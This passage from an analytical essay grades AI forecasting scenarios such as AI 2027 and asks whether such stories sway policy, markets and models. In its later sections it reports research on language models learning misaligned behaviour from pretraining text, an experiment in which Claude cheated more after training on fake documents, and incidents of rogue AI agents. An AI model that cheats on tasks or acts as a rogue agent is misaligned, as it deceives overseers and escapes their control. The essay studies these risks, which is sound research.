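The first claim was hard to get wrong, because OpenAI had already released an agent called Operator. The third is the best of the four. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. But on the benchmark, Kokotajlo's team missed by 10.5 points, while a prediction of no change would have missed by 2.5.

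So the passage got every direction right, but of its two most surprising claims, one was right and the other was far off. A scenario can also score well because it is vague. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, and that his team accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for detail.

### *What 2026 looks like*, five years later

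Kokotajlo published the scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. His team credits it with predicting chain of thought (models that write out their reasoning), inference scaling (using more computing power to answer a question), export controls on chips, and training runs that cost $100 million.

All four happened, but some were more impressive predictions than others. Kokotajlo expected the $100 million training runs by 2023 because he extended a trend that other researchers had already measured. He was right that the United States would restrict China's access to chips, but Astral Codex Ten points out that he expected this in mid-2024, and it happened in late 2022.

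The other two predictions are much harder to explain as trend-following. Kokotajlo imagined chatbots writing "notes to self" to reach better answers. In his scenario, by 2025 companies have lost interest in making models bigger and instead run them for longer, in groups that divide up the work. He told Collier that at each point he had asked what the obvious next step was, and that he got somewhat lucky with the exact years.

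An independent reader went through the first three years claim by claim in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Year in the scenario | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **All three** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

The share of fully correct claims falls from 78 percent in the first year to 50 percent in the second and 44 percent in the third. We should expect this decline when each year of a story builds on the one before, and it is a reason to trust the later chapters of any scenario less.

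Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but most of the factories fell behind schedule and the shortage got worse. He also expected no substantially bigger models that year, but companies trained some. He thought hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots by 2026, but he now puts the number in the billions.

The biggest miss in Kokotajlo's story was the prediction that AI-written propaganda and censorship would grow until Western liberals and conservatives used separate sets of technology. Kokotajlo admits he was probably wrong, but adds that the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, since people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He may be right, but a grader shouldn't give credit for an effect that nobody has measured.

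He also correctly predicted when one important event would happen, but was wrong about how. In his scenario, capable AI agents emerge in 2025 from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. The agents did arrive in 2025, but companies had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. Grading the scenario only on the date would miss this error, which would have led someone using it as a guide in 2023 to follow the wrong research.

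### How the authors measured AI 2027's pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the speed of real-world progress with the timeline in AI 2027. They gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, if the scenario reaches some level after six months and the world takes nine, the pace is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67.

In February 2026 they graded 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. The mean across all 15 was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent. They preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and this gave 58 to 66 percent. Their headline figure was about 65 percent.

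The choice of average matters because the authors turn the pace into a date. The story begins in April 2025, and their calculation has AI automating coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. If the pace p stays the same, the real date is April 2025 plus 1.75 ÷ p years:

| Pace | When AI automates coding |
|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 |

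The same 15 predictions therefore give dates almost a year apart. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect the pace to stay constant either. They thought computing power and research staff would grow more slowly, so they expected the whole transition from automated coding to superintelligence to come later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The revenue prediction was among the most accurate. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the team had predicted $18 billion. Time horizons are harder to grade. METR's 80 percent horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph the team had shared, which contained an error. The team thinks a fair figure lies between the two. A strict grader would use the graph, because that is the prediction most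 readers saw.

The SWE-bench score was one of the lowest-scoring items. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story. The lowest score, 17 percent, was for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a member of the AI 2027 team said this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The error was therefore partly in the team's estimate of the present rather than in its forecast.

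*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier review by an outsider, was more favorable. It found that everything the scenario predicted by August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and it put actual progress about one month behind the scenario. A one-month delay over six months means progress is at about 83 percent of the scenario's pace, and the delay will keep growing if that pace continues.

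The team raised its own figure to about 75 percent in July 2026 and gave a range of 70 to 90 percent in August. Some of that increase comes from a change of method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. Dropping them is reasonable if the aim is to measure current speed, but removing a score as low as SWE-bench's raises the average even if nothing else has changed.

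### The 2026 chapters

AI Futures Project considers AI 2027's chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. In the story, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) independently estimates that AI sped up engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later. Engineering is only part of research, and experiments still take time, so overall progress probably sped up less than in the story.

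Nobody could measure this uplift well, though. A METR study of programmers found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times in an April survey, and Kokotajlo's estimate in August was 2 times. With estimates this far apart, almost any prediction about uplift can look roughly right.

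The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", did worse. As far as the team could tell, its main event, the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, had not happened by August. The chapter's numbers were more accurate. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, compared with six in the story, and the team still thought 12 percent was a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power. A grader shouldn't simply count correct details, because a chapter can get details like these right and still be wrong about its main event.

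Two other differences matter for the rest of the plot. By 2026 the fictional OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but the team doesn't think Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level, partly because neither is secure against its own AI agents. The race is also closer than in the story, with the best American companies zero to two months apart instead of three to nine. In the story, one committee can decide whether the most advanced AI in the world keeps running. Such a decision by one company would matter much less when several others have AIs that are nearly as advanced.

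The team also predicted that by the end of 2026 the leading company would have annual revenue of $55 billion and be worth $2.5 trillion. By the time of the Second Thoughts discussion, revenue was further ahead of the scenario than it had been in February. Another prediction, an 80 percent time horizon of about three working weeks, may never be properly graded. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

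### The authors' changing dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts several times and also changed which milestone they forecast. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, is reached when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The table gives each author's median forecast.

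| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

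Kokotajlo's dates for the automated coder come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

After the December forecast, press reports described a retreat from 2027. They were partly right, because both authors had moved their dates later during 2025. But when AI 2027 came out, 2027 was only their most likely single year, and their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's new date is about five years after 2027, but his median had moved by about two. In January 2026 AI Futures Project published a post to correct what it called common misunderstandings about these dates, to which the scenario's title had contributed.

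The August update moved the dates slightly earlier. Its three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The update acknowledged that its authors might have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views.

Three months later they decided that they had been too slow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the investigation took 11 weeks, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also guessed that about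 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI. That would attribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 to AI, meaning progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution.

In AI 2027, AI doesn't provide that much acceleration until about April 2027, so on this measure the world is five months ahead of the story. This doesn't directly contradict the August figure of 70 to 90 percent, which was an average over many measures. But it does count against the August forecast, because even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November. Either something happened that was very unlikely according to the forecast, or METR's estimate is too high.

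There are good reasons to be careful with that estimate. METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how hard it assumed the tests were. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi complains that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the same blogger, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

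Ramez Naam disagrees more strongly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses OpenAI's data on its internal work to show that the length of real tasks its AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in AI 2027 or in projections from METR's tests. Both findings could be correct, because METR's estimate for Anthropic relies mostly on tests with clear goals and answers that a computer can check. AI might be improving twice as fast on those tests while improving less on vague, messy work. An AI that runs a company's research would need to do the messy work well too, so Naam's evidence is directly relevant to the 2027 chapters.

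### How far to trust the track record

Most people heard of *What 2026 looks like* because it turned out well. If 20 people each wrote a scenario with a 5 percent chance of doing that well by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Lists that include failures help correct for this selection effect. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by 2025, and that another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Luck does not fully explain Kokotajlo's record, since the early chapters of AI 2027 also did well, but two scenarios by one author are a small sample.

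*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts over 18 months and finds that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The AI 2027 scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Todd suggests a simple rule, which is to expect whatever company leaders promise within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. Nobody has yet shown that detailed scenarios predict AI progress more accurately than this rule.

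Predicting benchmark scores accurately might not tell us much about broader timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress* points out that people can agree about future scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because some of them think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

The AI 2027 team also graded its own predictions. To its credit, it chose the less flattering average and published a spreadsheet of its estimates. But one reader noticed that it had judged the gap between companies without naming the leader. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) limits this freedom in grading by stating in advance what evidence would change each verdict. It grades *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three major predictions on track, two open, two too early to judge, and one clearly wrong, the prediction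 that openly released models would fade away.

Forecasts with probabilities are easier to score than stories. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names an easier task and a harder one in each of five areas, and gives AI about an 80 percent chance of managing each easy task by the end of the year and 20 percent for each hard one. If those probabilities are well judged, AI should manage about four of the easy tasks and one of the hard ones. A scenario has no such numbers, so a reader can't tell whether a miss reflects poor judgment.

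Readers have so far checked only the parts of AI 2027 set before AI takes over AI research, so its most important claims remain ungraded. Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 scenario covered the steps from text predictors to agents, while AI 2027 covers more such steps in less time, including the intelligence explosion. He thought his record should carry some weight, "but not infinite". Whether AI systems share their developers' goals is even harder to check. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

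The forecast for 2027 will be easier to grade, but since August 2026 it has been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically possible. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and nobody has slowed development, the forecast was wrong. If companies or governments do slow down, as the authors want, graders will have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

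## Do AI scenarios influence events, markets and AI systems themselves?

People who grade a scenario usually assume that it had no effect on what happened. That assumption is less safe for *AI 2027*, which has had some powerful readers, than for a blog post with a few hundred readers. Vice President J. D. Vance, who wins the 2028 election in the story, said in 2025 that he had read it and that it worried him, according to the Croatian news site tportal.

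AI 2027 got Vance's attention, but to tell whether it changed a decision, we would have to know what he had planned before reading it, what he did afterwards, and why. In the interview where he discussed it, Ross Douthat of the New York Times also asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and someone who took the scenario entirely seriously could give the same answer.

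### Two films that Reagan watched

Older cases are easier to judge because historians have the records. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a thriller in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan recounted the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

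In this case each step is on record, from the film to the president's question, the investigation and the directive. The film prompted the question, and Vessey's inquiry supplied the evidence. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had described the weakness in a 1967 paper, so officials could have acted on it at any time in the 16 years before the film. The film also didn't determine the remedy. The directive gave the National Security Agency a role in protecting civilian computers, which Congress disliked and largely reversed in 1987.

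*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, is a weaker case. About 100 million Americans watched it in November 1983. Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". People often credit the film for the treaty he signed with the Soviet Union in 1987, which eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. But Reagan had already called for making nuclear weapons obsolete in March 1983, a NATO exercise that November alarmed the Soviet leadership, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Although the diary is good evidence of how the film made Reagan feel, it is poor evidence that there would have been no treaty without it.

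Vance's known response to AI 2027 looks more like a personal reaction than a change in policy. Its authors have gained access to politicians, though. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) is the five-minute talk Kokotajlo gave to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He asked for much more transparency, complaining that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents with rogue AI agents and had just six days on the premises. He also wanted companies to shift computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of theirs for AI research and development, and he suggested 10 percent as an example.

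Kokotajlo doesn't mention AI 2027 in the talk. He introduces himself as someone who used to forecast AI for OpenAI, and he returns several times to the attack on Hugging Face that summer. The senators may have wanted to hear from him because of the scenario, his old job or the attack, and the transcript doesn't show which of these mattered. Even if the scenario helped bring about the hearing, that wouldn't mean it had changed any law.

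He may be hoping for a slower kind of influence. tportal quotes him as saying that an American president will one day panic about AI, and that he hopes ideas like "Plan A" will be part of the public debate by then. If he is right, the lack of a decision so far is weak evidence about whether the scenario will matter later.

### Citrini's memo from 2028

Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday 22 February 2026 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". The essay seemed to have an effect within a day. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, is the top finance writer on Substack, and he claimed that his own portfolio had gained more than 200 percent since May 2023 (Fortune, 2026). He therefore had an audience of investors who thought he had been right before.

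Most of it is a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 share index is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. Both happened because AI worked extremely well.

The scenario begins with companies finding that they can use coding agents to build their own versions of software they rent, so they demand discounts. Software firms also lose sales because they charge for each user, so a client that dismisses 15 percent of its staff cancels 15 percent of its licences. The software firms respond by dismissing their own staff and buying more AI.

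The same thing then happens elsewhere. One company in the memo cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million. Meanwhile, consumers let AI agents shop for them. The agents compare every delivery app, renegotiate subscriptions and avoid the 2 to 3 percent fee on card payments, which hurts companies that relied on customers not bothering to look for cheaper options.

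In Citrini's scenario, a product manager who earned $180,000 loses her job and starts driving for Uber for $45,000. She spends less, and drivers' wages fall because thousands of others also turn to driving. Companies that sell to these people lose revenue and cut more staff to protect their profits. Well-paid workers had also been the safest mortgage borrowers, so the damage reaches the banks. Citrini calls this a feedback loop with "no natural brake".

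### How much of the sell-off did the essay cause?

Linas writes in the financial technology newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that the essay "moved the Dow 821 points". That Monday DoorDash fell 6.6 percent, the investment firm KKR 9 percent and IBM nearly 13 percent. Linas adds that 16 million people read the essay on X, where the investor Michael Burry had shared it.

The timing is suggestive, but other news broke over the same weekend and on the Monday. President Trump had announced new tariffs. Anthropic also said its coding tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that is very important to IBM's business, which probably explains much of IBM's fall. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) is more careful than Linas. It says the week's dip may have been the first "partly caused" by a self-published work of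 fiction, and notes that investors had sold shares in several earlier AI scares.

DoorDash gives a better clue, since Citrini had singled it out as the "poster child" for companies that depend on customers' habits. Economists would compare its fall with what they would expect from the rest of the market:

unexplained fall = actual fall − (usual sensitivity × market fall)

Suppose, for illustration, that DoorDash usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, and that the market fell 2 percent. We would expect DoorDash to fall 3 percent, so the other 3.6 points of its fall might be due to the essay or to other news about the company. The case that the essay had an effect would be much stronger if other companies that Citrini named also fell by more than expected, and similar companies it didn't name fell by less.

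Even then, a fall in the share price wouldn't prove that investors believed the story. A trader who found it ridiculous could have sold on Monday morning because she expected others to take it seriously. The fall also didn't follow the plot, in which investors stay euphoric until October 2026 and ignore the early signs.

The essay might make the later events in its scenario more or less likely. If lenders read it and become reluctant to finance software companies, some of those companies could run out of money and lay off staff earlier. But lenders could also refuse the riskiest loans in 2026, leaving fewer to default in 2027.

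### The economists' rebuttals

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply by Frank Flight within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its arguments. Job postings for software engineers on Indeed were 11 percent higher than a year before, and the share of people using generative AI daily at work was fairly stable. Flight also expected adoption to follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, even if AI was improving fast.

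The job figures are evidence against Citrini's claim that layoffs had begun in early 2026, but not against most of its memo, in which the sharp fall in white-collar job advertisements doesn't come until the end of that year.

Flight argues that the price of computing power could act as the kind of brake Citrini says is missing. Suppose an AI system could do a $60,000 job for $30,000 a year. If every company bought such systems at once, computing power would become scarce and the price might rise to $90,000, so companies would keep their employees. Citrini assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper, so the two disagree about whether the supply of chips and electricity can grow faster than demand.

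They also disagree about whether the profits from AI would be spent. Flight argues that higher productivity lowers prices and raises profits, which their owners then spend, invest or pay in tax. He says Citrini can be right only if labour income collapses and the owners of capital spend nothing. That condition is too strict. Suppose AI moves $100 billion from wages to profits, and the workers would have spent $95 billion of it. If the owners spend or invest $60 billion, total demand falls by $35 billion, which could hurt the economy even though most of the money still circulates. But a central bank can cut interest rates and a government can cut taxes, so the shortfall need not become a spiral.

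A possibility between the two is that AI leaves workers worse off for decades without a crash in 2027. Something similar happened in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period the "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels. The analyst Paul Kedrosky brought it up with Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times, one of Citrini's critics. Lichtenberg reports that Allen thinks the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s.

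Ordinary forecasters didn't adopt Citrini's view. The University of Arizona's *S&P Global US Forecast Update June 2026* (2026) summarises S&P Global's baseline, which has no recession and unemployment of 4.5 percent in 2026. S&P Global gave that baseline a 50 percent chance and a more pessimistic scenario 25 percent. Citrini didn't give a probability for its scenario.

### Can AI systems learn to misbehave from stories?

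Language models learn by predicting text, and a lot of the text about AI describes systems that deceive or kill people. If a model learns from this text how AI systems usually act, it might act that way too. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies this idea, as saying it is still "pretty hypothetical".

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words), but the material about AI differed. One got ordinary web text. Another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Others got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as articles, lectures and science fiction, in which AI systems in tempting situations behaved either badly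 or well. These documents made up about 1 percent of the total.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. They had an AI write the questions based on well-known texts on AI safety, including AI 2027. One question puts the model in the position of Agent-4, an AI in that scenario that has to decide whose goals its successor will have. So AI 2027 has at least influenced how some researchers test AI.

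The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the situations in the "covered" questions but not for the "new" ones. For the last column, they asked the covered questions again after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to behave as an assistant.

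| Material about AI | Covered questions | New questions | Covered, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AI added in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The training text clearly affected the models' answers, and good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. Surprisingly, the model in the third row, which was trained on text about bad AI throughout, did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Bad examples that came late, however, did lasting harm.

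These results don't show that AI 2027 makes models dangerous. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two answers is different from sabotaging a company. The post-training was fairly simple and mostly dealt with other risks. The researchers also added about 5.5 billion tokens, as much text as 110,000 stories of 50,000 tokens each, so they didn't test the effect of a single story.

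Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction about good AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. It worked much less well than the synthetic documents, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things. This result is relevant to a project by Aaron Silverbook, who received $5,000 to produce about 5,000 novels in which AI goes well, according to *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*. Tice and colleagues thank his team for some of the stories they used.

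The paper appeared as a poster at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, but reviewers don't repeat experiments. Other researchers could repeat these, because the team published its models and data and estimates that training one model costs about $35,000. Training each version several times would be a useful start, since the team could only afford to do it once.

### "Take out the raccoons"

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, had replied to this worry in 2025 with *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which argues that post-training shapes a model's values more than pretraining text does. Claude's pretraining text included many stories about murderous robots, yet Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be. The reply also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which Claude was trained on fake documents saying that it often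 cheated on its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

Tice and colleagues' results support part of this. Post-training reduced misaligned answers in most of their models. But two models with identical post-training gave misaligned answers 34 and 9 percent of the time because their earlier training text differed. Early text can therefore matter more than the team expected, at least when the post-training is aimed at something else.

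The team also argues that one more scenario makes very little difference, and that companies can remove such texts from their training data. Its main point is that nobody should switch on a superintelligence whose behaviour depends on details like these. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that it would be like finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket, in which case you should remove the raccoons but also stay off the rocket.

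That is a good argument about who is to blame, but it is less comforting as a prediction, because the companies in AI 2027 launch systems they don't understand, and Kokotajlo thinks real companies might too. If they do, the contents of the training data matter. Filtering that data would cost little compared with the rest of training, although Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better.

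### An excuse to go faster

Kokotajlo takes another danger more seriously, and told jasmi.news that it does "keep me up at night a bit". He worries that AI companies will put AI 2027 in presentations to investors, raise more money and go faster. They might also use it to justify cutting corners on safety, since the story shows China and less careful competitors close behind.

He gave two reasons for publishing anyway. First, he doubts that AI 2027 makes much difference to companies that want to race, because they will find some justification. Second, people have to know about a danger before they can avoid it. He compared keeping quiet to sitting on a bus heading for a cliff and telling nobody, for fear that the driver will accelerate.

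A scenario could influence the public without influencing AI companies, if the companies have already made up their minds and the public hasn't. The effect on governments is harder to judge, because a president might learn about both the danger of AI and the race to build it from the same story.

A simple game shows how a scenario could encourage countries either to race or to slow down. Two countries each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 10 points. A country that races gets 6 whatever the other does, and a country that slows down alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the other country slows down, slowing down earns 10p points on average, so it is the better choice only when p is above 60 percent.

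Suppose each government thinks the probability p that the other will slow down is 70 percent, so both slow down. They then read a vivid scenario about a race and lower their estimates to 50 percent. Both now race, which confirms their lower estimates. But if the scenario also convinces them that racing is likely to end in disaster and is worth only 3 points, slowing down is better whenever p is above 30 percent. Both therefore still slow down at 50 percent, even though they trust each other less.

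An author can't control which lesson readers take from a scenario, though including a second ending or a workable treaty might help. This is another reason to publish recommendations along with the warning, as Saffron Huang wanted.

### When a warning works

Sarma and colleagues describe this as a general feature of forecasting. Optimistic forecasts of AI attract money and talent, which can speed up development, while pessimistic ones may do the opposite. Their example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry began to plan around it, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think such shared expectations can be useful, for instance in planning safety research, but they warn that forecasters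 and AI companies belong to the same circles and can make the same mistakes.

If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, it looks as though there was never anything to worry about.

Suppose a sceptic gives a 50 percent chance that a danger is real, and a real danger would lead to disaster 40 percent of the time if nobody acted. If nobody acts and there is no disaster, the sceptic should lower the 50 percent to about 38. But if people take measures that would certainly have prevented a disaster, there would be none whether or not the danger was real, so the sceptic should stay at 50 percent. Someone who then says "you see, nothing happened" is wrongly treating the lack of a disaster as evidence that the danger wasn't real.

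Authors can also abuse this by claiming they prevented whatever they got wrong. To rule that out, they should say beforehand which measures would change the outcome and by how much, and readers should check whether anyone took those measures.

Kokotajlo's testimony comes fairly close to doing this. He told the senators there was about a 50 percent chance that AI would be doing the whole AI research process by the end of 2028, but that the trend lines would bend if companies really slowed down. If they had cut research computing from 50 to 10 percent of their total right after the hearing, research would go about 2.2 times slower by his rule of thumb. The progress he expected by the end of 2028, 27 months after the hearing, would then take until about September 2031. A critic who finds people still doing AI research in 2029 should check how much computing power companies used for research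 before deciding that Kokotajlo was wrong.
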